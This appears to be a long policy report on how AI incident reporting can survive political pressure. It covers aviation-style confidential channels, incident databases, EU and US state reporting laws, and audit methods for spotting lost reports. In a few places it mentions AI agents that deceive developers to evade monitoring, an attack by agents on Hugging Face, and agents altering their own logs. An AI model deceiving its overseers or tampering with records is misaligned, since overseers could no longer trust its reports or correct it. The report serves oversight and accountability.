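|---|---|---|
| Replace the channel's head with a loyalist | A fixed term and removal only for cause; a copy of every report to a second body at once | The courts; for the copies, a second body the leader doesn't control |
| Cut the budget | Several years' funding and a minimum number of readers, set in law | The legislature |
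| Demand reporters' names | Return or destroy identities within days; make disclosure a crime | Nobody, once the names are gone; the courts, before that |
| Narrow the definition of an incident | Accept any problem in the reporter's own words; require public comment before a change | The channel's staff; the courts, for the comment rule |
| Leave reports unread | Deadlines, after which a report goes automatically to an auditor or a legislative committee | Whoever receives it next |

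The US Special Counsel was removed in 2025 despite a rule against removal without cause. Sending each report to a second office is probably a better defense, because a loyalist who runs one office can't bury a report that another office already has. The second office has to be outside the leader's hierarchy, unlike the complaint offices that appointees ran in Brazil. A state auditor or an opposition-chaired committee might qualify. The second office's copy should leave out the reporter's name, because it is easier to pressure someone into revealing the name when two offices have it.

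A leader who demands names from ASRS will get very few, because NASA has already returned them to the reporters. The only names still at risk are those on reports that arrived in the last few days or that NASA passed to prosecutors and investigators. This is the strongest defense in the table because it doesn't require anyone to be brave when the leader makes the demand. A new leader could order the channel to keep names in future, but the staff would have to be told, and they could warn people before the next report arrived.

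Leaders can reduce the number of reported incidents by narrowing the definition of an incident, without attracting much attention. If a minister decided that an AI error counts only when it costs a claimant more than $1,000, the number would fall the next day without anyone lying. ASRS avoids this by accepting reports of any "actual or potential discrepancies" in aviation safety, whether or not anyone broke a rule. About 42% of its reports don't involve a violation. An AI channel should store each report as the person wrote it and keep any official classification separate, so that someone can recount incidents under the old definition.

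Unread reports are the hardest to guard against, because an official can meet a reply deadline by sending a polite letter without reading the report. Requiring the reply to answer a factual question helps, such as whether the tool still counts back pay as income. If the answer is false, the next caseworker who sees the error can prove it. The law could also protect someone who goes to the press after a deadline passes, as the EU's whistleblower rules do in some cases.

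Most of these defenses depend on a legislature or court that the leader doesn't control. Without one, a channel's founders can still design it to remove reporters' names, preserve the original wording of reports, and send copies outside the organization. They should do this before the AI tool becomes a political success, while a minister who asks for a weaker channel would still have to explain why.

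### Does immunity protect the guilty?

Bond had figures to support his complaint, which a passenger could reasonably share. In 1976 and 1977, the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and couldn't pursue another 116 because of immunity, more than a quarter of the 440 cases. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation.

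Burton answered that the FAA had caused much of the damage itself. In about 28% of the halted cases, it hadn't checked with NASA within the 45 days allowed. In 40%, its own equipment or procedures were deficient. If those groups don't overlap, about 37 halted cases over two years had neither problem. The advisory committee's chairman added that none of the known abuses had involved an accident, injury or death. The 1979 compromise then dealt with the worst problem by ending protection for people who hadn't reported anything themselves.

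Regulators and companies also disagree about how much carelessness to forgive. New Zealand's regulator has tried to punish only recklessness, while Alaska Airlines let managers exclude an employee who made more than one error if they saw a general lack of care. A common way to decide, called the "substitution test", is to consider whether someone with similar training and experience would have done the same in that situation. If other caseworkers with 40 claims a week would also have accepted the tool's figure, punishing one won't make future letters more accurate.

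An agency should give immunity to people who report errors, but not to people who receive those reports and do nothing. Under the FAA's terms, immunity covers only accidental violations, and a department head who keeps a tool running after three warnings can't plausibly call that an accident.

False reports are a smaller problem for a channel like ASRS than for one that names culprits. A pilot gains little by inventing a hazard, since NASA removes the names of everyone she mentions and the FAA can't act against them based on her report. Rewards give people more reason to file false reports. Beri and Baker argue that the success rate of false tips matters, rather than their number, and the SEC paid only 47 people in the year it received nearly 25,000 tips.

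Some officials might also use the reporting channel to attack a minister they dislike. A technician can identify most false complaints by testing the tool. Unchecked complaints shouldn't count as proof that a tool has failed, however many people signed them.

### Where aviation is a poor guide

Pilots have a personal reason to report hazards, because they may die from one they ignore. Most AI users lack that reason. If a caseworker ignores the back pay error, a stranger loses two months of rent support and the caseworker is unharmed. An AI reporting channel therefore can't count on the same enthusiasm.

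Their bosses also have different incentives. A transport minister can't hide an airliner crash, so even a self-interested one has a reason to hear about near misses. The minister who announced the savings from the benefits tool may go years before anyone adds up the wrong payments. In *Drawing the Line*, the psychologist Hudson lists three reasons why people in aviation may not report: looking unprofessional, fear of prosecution, and having news that people in authority don't want to hear. ASRS was designed mainly to address the fear of punishment. For AI tools under political pressure, the bigger obstacle may be that leaders don't want to hear the news, and immunity does little about that.

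Pilots also belong to one profession, with licenses, a common vocabulary and a union strong enough to refuse the FAA's first offer. The people who use AI at work include nurses, clerks and soldiers, many of whom have never met anyone else with the same complaint. Even within aviation, being a professional seems to have mattered. ASRS received most of its early reports from professionals, and its advisory committee found in 1979 that other people didn't know enough about it. Even the reports from private flying came mainly from professional crews of sophisticated aircraft. Someone who uses an AI tool twice a month is more like a weekend pilot than an airline captain, and may likewise know too little about a reporting channel to use it.

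Hospitals, railroads and fire services have built reporting systems on the ASRS model, according to NASA, so the model at least appeals to people outside aviation. An AI channel would probably work better if it started with groups that already have something like the pilots' solidarity. Nurses could report a clinical chatbot through their professional body, and caseworkers could report the benefits tool through their union. Those organizations could negotiate the channel's terms, as the pilots did, and tell their members to stop using it if anyone broke those terms.

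## Recording and publishing AI incidents

An organization can fix a reported AI failure without leaving any public record of it. If the benefits office corrects the income field and closes the caseworker's report about back pay, the next office that buys the tool may have to discover the same error. With a good incident database, that office could learn about the error beforehand. So far, AI failures have reached public records mainly through the news, though a few new laws require companies to report some of the worst ones to governments.

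### Collections built from the news

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository, which both rely on publicly available reports, mostly from the news and trade press. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and modeled it on aviation's safety databases. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to search the news instead of relying on people to submit reports.

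| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of entries | Published reports that anyone can submit | News articles that software finds | Published reports that anyone can submit |
| What gets in | An alleged harm or near harm involving AI, if there is a plausible argument for it | Events that fit the OECD's definitions of an incident or a hazard | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation |
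| Size | Entries numbered up to 1618 by July 2026 | About 18,935 in November 2026 | Hundreds in 2025 |
| Editing | Editors review submissions | AI writes the summaries and the reasons for inclusion | Editors review submissions |

The sizes of these databases don't measure how often AI fails. The OECD monitor's total rose by about 1,300 between mid-September and mid-November 2026, or roughly 23 a day. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July, fewer than two a day. The monitor grows faster partly because it uses software to search for entries and partly because it counts hazards. Its entries for November 10 include a forecast of job losses in Germany over the next 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data center parts.

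The smaller collection depends on what its editors decide to look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains that reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election prompted the editors to search back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Totals for past years also change as editors add older cases, so the figures in Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) may not match the database's latest totals.

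### What the news leaves out

Atherton sorted the 148 entries by theme. Scams and impersonation account for 27, and political influence operations for 25. Only eight come under public-sector power, civil rights and automated decisions by institutions, including the strike on the school in Minab.

Many of the recorded harms left evidence outside the organization that used the AI, such as a victim, a crashed vehicle or a court file. Invented legal citations turn up repeatedly because a judge or an opposing lawyer can look for the case and find that it doesn't exist. A caseworker who corrects a wrong income figure leaves no outside evidence for a journalist to find.

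Her near miss would qualify under the AI Incident Database's rule, but someone would have to publish it first. Near misses may well be the largest group of AI failures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI failures follow a similar pattern, a collection that relies on newsworthy harm will miss most of them.

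If the people who know about an AI failure keep quiet, a database built from news will miss it. When Brazil's environment ministry banned its staff from giving interviews, it also cut off the journalists such a database would depend on. The editors can search harder, as Atherton did in Kosovo, but they can only find what somebody has already made public.

Even when a failure comes to light, its database entry often doesn't explain the cause. In 2023, the AI Incident Database began tagging official responses from developers and users of the AI, in the hope that these would supply technical details. Richards and colleagues found that by early 2025 only 5.8% of new incidents had such a response. Incidents in which a big technology company had both built and used the AI often drew few or no formal responses, so knowing which company was responsible didn't reliably lead to an explanation.

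An entry could list the sources of risk behind an incident, including organizational and cultural ones. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, a researcher used public reports to identify 24 such sources. He could do this because official investigators had examined the crash and published their findings, which doesn't happen for most incidents in the database.

### Legal duties to report

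As of November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. The three US state laws apply to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in deciding who gets public services.

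| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A national authority or the EU's AI Office | Each country sets its own; where the AI Office is in charge, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Article 73 requires no publication |
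| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | A yearly anonymized summary, from January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | A yearly report |
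| Illinois's SB 315 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | A yearly anonymized summary, from January 2029 |

California's law is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. All three use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so New York and Illinois share California's high threshold for deaths, injuries and damage.

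The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the governor signed it, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a person is hurt or killed
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed
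- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke this

The back pay error falls far short of all of these. Even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have been a debatable case, because no injuries have been reported. OpenAI's lawyers would have had to decide whether the agents had deceived the company, and whether that showed a higher risk of catastrophe. The Illinois text also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out some of the uses political leaders would be most reluctant to discuss, such as lawful military targeting.

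### When the EU duty begins

Article 73, which requires companies to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems, began to apply on August 2, 2026, but it probably won't produce many reports before December 2027 because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed those rules to December 2, 2027, for uses such as employment and public services, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendment, which did not postpone Article 73 itself.

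Public agencies may have even longer to comply. The act will cover a system already in use in December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, its providers and users must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. A European benefits office that introduces its tool in 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore stay outside the reporting duty for nearly three years.

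Governments don't seem ready for the reports either. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published in summer 2026, only a few countries had told the European Commission whom to contact about the act.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate EU duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Today, OpenAI or Anthropic would be more likely to report under this duty than under Article 73.

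### The company has to know first

These duties all fall on companies, and none of them forces a frightened employee to speak up. In Illinois, the 72-hour period begins when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A court might decide that an engineer's knowledge counts as her employer's. But a case seems unlikely to reach court if she tells nobody, or if her manager asks her to keep rechecking the result until after the release.

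A report about a failing tool at an agency has to pass through more people. Under the EU's rules, an organization that uses a high-risk system must tell the provider "immediately" if it identifies a serious incident, which draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). This duty is among the postponed rules. Once it applies, a report of a serious error in the benefits tool would have to go from the caseworker to her team leader, the department head, the supplier and finally the authority. If the department head has softened "cuts people's rent support" to "some claims may benefit from manual review", the supplier's lawyer will not see a serious incident to report.

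Penalties can also encourage a company not to find out about its own failures. Wei and Heim note that firms sometimes keep fewer records when they fear a court will see them. They also describe carmakers that used misleading language with US safety investigators and denied that defects affected safety. One carmaker later voluntarily recalled its cars for the problems the investigators had identified.

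Audits could partly counter this. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers the company's safety framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A good auditor could discover that staff had flagged a problem but their report never reached anyone who decides what to send to the state.

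### Mandatory or voluntary, one body or several

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, to see which designs might suit AI. They found that few systems both help people learn from failures and hold someone responsible for them. The threat of punishment discourages reports, as the FAA found with pilots. The European Commission nevertheless wants to use Article 73 both to detect risks early and to ensure accountability.

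Mandatory reporting works best for serious harm. Wei and Heim cite a study of US laws that required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. The study found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average. The companies may have improved their security because they knew they would have to disclose breaches. Mandates also produce many reports. By one estimate, manufacturers with a legal duty to report file about 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US drug and medical device regulator's central database.

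Voluntary reporting is better suited to near misses, which are too numerous and too easy to hide for a mandate to work well. But it depends on companies choosing to join. The US railroad version of aviation's confidential reporting system had signed up only 23 of about 800 railroad companies by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing, since they compete fiercely, guard technical details and have almost no unions.

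The two kinds of system can run side by side. In the US, farm workers, doctors, poison control centers and several government agencies report or share information about harm from pesticides, because each sees a different part of it. This approach can go wrong, as in cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. A reporting system for AI incidents could avoid much of that by letting people report in several places with the same basic form and a shared database.

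Who runs an incident reporting system matters most under political pressure. A regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make it look bad, and Wei and Heim think agencies without regulatory powers tend to be better insulated from this pressure. A regulator could sensibly receive the mandatory reports of serious harm, while a body that can't punish anyone collects reports of near misses from staff. Other industries' experience supports this division, but nobody has yet shown that it works for AI.

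### What the forms don't ask about AI agents

The Illinois reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. That is enough to raise an alarm, but another company couldn't learn from it how to prevent the same failure, particularly if the failure involved AI agents taking hundreds of steps before anyone noticed.

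Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts what a report should contain when an attacker compromises an agent. Among other things, they want it to record:

- which tools the agent could use, which it actually used, and what each returned
- how much the agent's designers allowed it to do without a person, and how much it did on its own
- what data the agent read and where it came from, and what it changed
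- who or what gave the agent each task, and whose permissions it was using
- the messages between agents, if there were several

These details can change the lesson of an incident. Suppose an AI agent in the benefits office approves 200 wrong payments. If a clerk clicked "approve" on each one, the office may need to give her more time to check. If another agent passed on the instruction using a manager's permissions, more careful checking by clerks wouldn't help.

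The list is a preliminary proposal, and collecting everything on it would be expensive. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest using standard categories instead of free text to reduce the risk of leaks, but this could lose the reporter's own account. The database could publish the categories and restrict the original account to investigators.

An agent may also alter its own logs if its designers or an attacker want to hide something, so the researchers want storage that would reveal any tampering. Article 73's reporting duty depends on harm, so a company may not have to report a hijacked agent that somebody stopped before it did harm, even though another company could learn a lot from the incident.

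### Keeping the record through a change of leadership

A new government that dislikes an incident database can weaken it without abolishing it, by publishing late, removing entries or changing what counts as an incident. Five features would make this harder, but most have had little or no testing with AI incidents.

A law can set the publication date, as Illinois has done for its yearly summary, due every January 1 from 2029. No state has yet published such a summary. Government bodies can still miss legal deadlines. The AI Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025, but the Commission published a draft that September and still had no final version about a year after the deadline. A missed deadline does at least give journalists and opposition politicians a reason to ask where the document is.

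Anyone can download the entire AI Incident Database, so deleting the original wouldn't erase the copies, though no serious attempt at suppression has tested this. Lack of money may be a more immediate threat, since the organization that runs the database was seeking donations and its first sponsors in January 2026. For official reports, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to tell the Commission about every serious incident immediately, even if they take no action. Illinois developers must report to both the emergency management agency, which answers to the governor, and the attorney general, who is elected separately. Neither reporting requirement has been seriously tested yet.

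Public logs of changes and deletions in government records of AI incidents are still mainly a proposal. Editors have good reasons to change a database, such as correcting titles and adding older cases, but without a log, outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a cover-up. Illinois will require companies to explain the redactions in the safety documents they publish and to keep the full text for five years. The state could apply the same standard to its own incident record.

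Under the Illinois text, only the legislature can change the definitions, though the agency can recommend changes to the act. This protects good definitions from being weakened but also makes bad ones harder to fix. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. The study that Wei and Heim cite found that complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Legislatures can move quickly when they want to, however. The EU took only about nine months to turn the proposal to postpone its high-risk rules into law.

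The Illinois law also lets a developer bypass its definitions by following a federal law or guidance document that the state agency has designated as equivalent or stricter. That document need not require any report to Illinois. If companies took this option, the state's record could depend on what the federal government chose to share.

Staff as well as management have long filed incident reports in aviation, but there is hardly any record of this in AI. California and Illinois both require a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, which staff could use too. Under the Illinois text, however, officials "shall" review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public. If an engineer used the public channel to report something her company left out, officials would not have to read her report. If they had to read both, they could compare her account with the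 company's and ask about anything that appears only in hers.

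## Judging whether few reports mean few failures

A low number of recorded AI failures can come from a good tool, or from a bad tool in an office where reports disappear. An auditor can't tell which from the number alone, but can find out with a few other measurements.

### The arithmetic of lost reports

The number of recorded reports equals the number of failures multiplied by four shares:

recorded reports = failures × share noticed × share told × share passed up × share recorded

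Each share applies only to the failures left from the stage before. Suppose a tool fails 1,000 times in a year. Caseworkers notice half of the failures and report 40% of those to their team leaders. Team leaders pass half of these reports to head office, which records 80% of what it receives. The record contains 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 80 reports.

Then the minister announces how much money the tool will save, and staff become careful about reporting failures. Caseworkers tell their team leaders about failures half as often as before, and team leaders pass on half as much.

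| | Failures | Noticed | Told | Passed up | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 100 | 80 |
| Under pressure | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 25 | 20 |
| Under pressure, with twice as many failures | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 40 |

In the last row, the tool fails twice as often as at the start, but the record contains half as many reports. The agency could truthfully announce a 50% fall in recorded errors without anyone having deleted a report.

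Estimating the number of failures from the number of reports is risky. Suppose each of an auditor's four guesses at the shares may be off by up to a quarter, so that the 0.4, for example, might be between 0.3 and 0.5. If all four are off by the full quarter in the same direction, the number of failures behind 80 reports could be as low as 410 or as high as 3,160.

The shares are also averages, so a long record can still leave out the failures that would embarrass the minister most.

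### How much hospitals miss

Researchers have measured missing reports most thoroughly in hospitals, where patients' records provide a separate account of what went wrong. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), used a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. All had Medicare, federal health insurance mainly for people over 65. Nurses and medical coders screened their records, and physicians then reviewed 420 cases and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.

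The inspectors asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems had captured these events. The hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40, or 14%. Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the inspectors asked roughly two years later and hospitals may have lost some reports or withheld them for fear of lawsuits.

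Hospital administrators thought staff hadn't considered 62% of all the events reportable, for example because the harm was a known side effect or nobody had made an obvious mistake. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. These answers don't rule out fear, because administrators may not know when their staff are afraid. But staff had reported every patient fall in the sample and only one of 17 events involving catheters, and falls are a common focus of hospital safety work. Caseworkers might likewise stop thinking of a misread income as a failure after correcting one every week for a year.

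In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) found that staff reported an even lower share of harmful events at three large US hospitals with well-established safety programs. They searched 795 patient records for clues, or "triggers", such as an abnormal lab result or a dose of an antidote, and investigated each one. This method found 354 of the 393 harmful events found by any method. An automated search of billing-style discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four, or 1%. At one hospital, staff reported none of the 174 events.

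The institute that developed the trigger method partly funded the study, and all the researchers had ties to it. They also counted harm that nobody could have prevented, which staff may not think of as something to report. The 1% is therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes staff keep quiet about, and neither it nor the 14% can be used to estimate the share that goes unreported at a benefits office. But the trigger method would work well there. An auditor could search the benefits records for cases where a caseworker typed over the tool's figure or reversed a decision within a month.

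By 2018, hospitals were capturing more harmful events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that inspectors followed up 266 harmful events from that year and found that hospitals had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, with the rest unclear. The 35% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 14% because it also includes events that hospitals detected through record reviews and patient monitoring. Over the same period, the share of Medicare patients who suffered harm barely changed, from 27% to about a quarter, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*. A hospital that got better at detecting harm over those years could therefore have recorded far more of it while its patients were about as safe as before.

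Hospitals reported even fewer events to state governments. About 12% of the 2008 events met state reporting requirements, but hospitals reported only 1% of all the events, according to HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems*. In most cases that should have been reported but weren't, the hospital's own reporting system had never identified the event, so managers may have been unaware of it rather than covering it up.

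### Why more reports can go with fewer lawsuits

Companies whose staff use internal reporting systems more tend to face fewer lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes a study by two US professors, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, of these systems at more than 900 public companies. The systems took reports on matters such as accounting, harassment and theft. Stubben and Welch compared companies one standard deviation apart in how much staff used the system, which is roughly the gap between an average company and one with more use than five-sixths of the others. The company with more use had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%.

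Stubben and Welch argue that managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before anyone sues. If more reports simply meant more misconduct, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits, and probably more complaints to regulators, but the researchers found no sign of either.

Good management could also explain the pattern, since a well-run company may both encourage reports and give people less reason to sue. Companies that used their reporting systems more were older and more profitable, and companies with weak governance used theirs less. The data came from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems and benefits from the conclusion.

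A study of English hospitals gives less support for the link with lawsuits. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) state in the summary of *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* that hospitals with more reports had fewer legal claims, but their tables show no statistically significant link between claims and the overall reporting rate, and more claims where staff reported more harm. Reporting rates also had no significant link with death rates or patient satisfaction. They were somewhat higher where staff said the hospital encouraged reporting (correlation .26) and lower where staff said it punished people involved in incidents (−.18). Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is.

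Some managers treat a low number of reports as an achievement. In NAVEX's *Research Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, Stubben and Welch write that many executive teams had a "goal" of zero reports, and that a company can easily reach it by not telling employees about the reporting system. An agency head whose performance review includes a target for fewer AI complaints could meet that target the same way.

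### Checks an auditor can run

The best check is a random sample of cases that the tool has handled, including cases nobody complained about. An experienced caseworker redoes each one from the original documents without seeing the tool's answer. If she finds 12 errors in 300 cases, the error rate is about 4%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 7%. In an office that handles 20,000 cases a week, 4% is 800 errors. If the office recorded 30 reports that week, only about one error in 27 was recorded. Even a sample with no errors leaves some doubt, because a tool that gets 1% of cases wrong has about a 5% chance of making no errors in 300 cases.

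**Comparing similar units** takes less work. If two offices use the same tool on similar claims and one records 30 errors a month while the other records none, the second office is probably not reporting its errors. Edmondson's better-led wards recorded more errors, so the auditor should visit the office with no recorded errors first. She can also compare an office with its own past. A sharp drop in recorded errors soon after a new director arrives is suspicious if the tool and the workload stayed the same.

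Comparing the number of reports on all subjects with a benchmark can show whether staff are silent about everything or just about AI. The median organization in NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, on all subjects. At that rate, an office of 500 would receive about eight a year. If it receives eight about harassment and expenses but none about an AI tool that everyone uses, the auditor should find out why there are none about the tool.

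A fall in the **ratio of near misses to incidents** can be a sign of fear, because staff can hide a near miss more easily than a wrong letter that has reached a claimant. In the English hospitals, 70% of nearly 5.9 million reports involved no harm. If a benefits office goes from reporting 90 near misses and 10 incidents to reporting 20 and 10, its total has fallen by 70%, but the tool probably hasn't improved much, because a better tool should cause fewer of both. The ratio can also fall because staff have less time to check the tool's work and catch fewer errors before letters go out, which is a serious problem too.

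The **time from the first internal warning to the first action** shows how people higher up respond to warnings. The auditor finds the earliest email or note about a failure and counts the days until somebody paused the tool, changed it or told staff to check its results by hand. A meeting doesn't count as action. VA took about four months to withdraw the claims tool its fellow had criticized, while the Australian government took about five years to stop Robodebt after its lawyers' first warning. This check can make an office where people are afraid to write things down look faster than it was, since its first written warning may come long after the first spoken one.

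The auditor should also work out the **share of failures that managers first learned about from the press**, a court or a claimant's lawyer. If managers learned about seven of their ten worst failures this way, serious failures aren't reliably reaching them through the internal channel, however many minor complaints it collects. This share reveals little about everyday errors, because the press mostly covers dramatic harm, as databases built from news reports show. If a manager claims to have learned about a failure from a newspaper, but a caseworker had told her team leader about it a year earlier, the auditor has found the stage where the report got lost.

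**Confidential staff surveys** can measure some of the shares directly. *Obscured by administrative data?* surveyed nurses and care assistants at two Boston-area hospitals about whether they had been injured at work in the past year. The answer options distinguished injuries they had reported from those they hadn't. Of the 2,000 workers sampled, 79% responded.

An auditor could ask caseworkers whether the tool gave them a wrong result last month and, if so, whether they told anyone. If 300 saw a wrong result and 120 of them told someone, the reporting rate is about 40%. An outside body should run the survey and keep the answers from managers, but the most frightened staff may still not respond. A survey also can't count errors that nobody noticed, so it doesn't replace the random sample.

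### Estimating the total from two lists

Comparing two separate lists of failures can show roughly how many failures are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch already have a mark.

Suppose staff have reported 60 failures, auditors working separately have found 100, and 12 failures are on both lists. Staff therefore reported 12% of the failures the auditors found. If they also reported 12% of all failures, the total is 60 ÷ 0.12 = 500. The two lists together contain 60 + 100 − 12 = 148 different failures, so about 352 are on neither.

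The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If chance had produced 8 matches instead of 12, the estimate would be 750, and with 16 it would be 375. Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues (2008), in *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice*, used five methods to look for harmful events among the patients of five family doctors. They found 68 events, but no two methods found the same one, so the calculation would require dividing by zero.

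Both lists also have to cover the same kind of failure. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, compared 498 harmful events from patient records in 14 Dutch hospitals with staff reports, patient complaints and legal claims. Only 18 of the events appeared in any of these. Staff had filed 353 reports about patients in the sample, but only 12 concerned a harmful event that the record reviewers had found. Because staff were mostly reporting other things, a two-list estimate based on these lists would be far too high.

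The estimate comes out too low when both lists contain the same easy cases. The figures of 60, 100 and 12 could just as well come from 1,000 failures, of which 200 are obvious and 800 are subtle:

| | All failures | Staff report | Auditors find | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 200 | 50 | 44 | 50 × 44 ÷ 200 = 11 |
| Subtle | 800 | 10 | 56 | 10 × 56 ÷ 800 = 0.7 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 100 | about 12 |

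The auditor would estimate 500 failures, half the true number, because almost all the matches come from obvious failures. Estimating obvious and subtle failures separately would help in principle, but she would expect less than one match among the subtle ones, which is too few for an estimate.

Something similar happens if auditors begin with the cases staff complained about. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) showed that estimates can be seriously wrong when one source refers cases to the other. Choosing the audited cases at random removes this problem and part of the easy-case problem, because staff reports then don't affect which cases auditors examine. Auditors may still miss the same subtle errors as staff.

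Nobody can fully test whether two lists are independent, as *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) explains. In practice, being on one list often makes a case more likely to be on the other. If the auditor has matched the lists carefully, 500 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

The method has worked reasonably well for injuries at work. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* reports that estimates of workplace deaths in Norway based on two registers agreed with the number researchers found in four. Deaths are easier to define and match than misread bank statements, though. In Sweden, researchers combined two registers containing 82,949 different injuries and estimated that another 13,522 were in neither. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in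 Sweden* estimates that 22.6% of injuries went unreported among workers in insecure jobs, compared with 15% among those in standard ones. An auditor of an AI tool could compare temporary and permanent staff in the same way.

### Innocent explanations of a low count

An auditor has to rule out more ordinary reasons for a low number of reports before concluding that staff are afraid to report. Several of these reasons can apply at once.

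| Possible explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The tool works well, or has improved | Compare random samples of cases from before and after the change |
| Staff rarely use the tool | Divide the reports by the number of cases it handled, not the number of people with an account |
| Staff don't notice the errors | Put known errors into practice cases and count how many staff catch |
| Staff don't think the errors are worth reporting | Show them real examples and ask which they would report |
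| Staff report the errors under another label | Search the text of all reports for the tool's name and for typical errors |
| Staff go straight to the supplier | Compare the office's record with the supplier's help desk requests |
| The definition of an incident changed | Recount both periods under the old definition |
| The reports are waiting for someone to record them | Count reports by the date staff sent them |

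Even when there is an innocent explanation for the low number of reports, the tool may still be unsafe. If staff catch only 10% of the known errors in practice cases, reports are low because staff miss errors, not because anyone has silenced them, but claimants are still getting wrong letters. The office needs to help staff check the tool's work.

### When the organization refuses to cooperate

An auditor without access to internal records can't draw a random sample of all cases, calculate the ratio of near misses or reliably date the first warning. An inspector general can demand those records, but a journalist, a union or a claimants' group has to rely on what is visible from outside.

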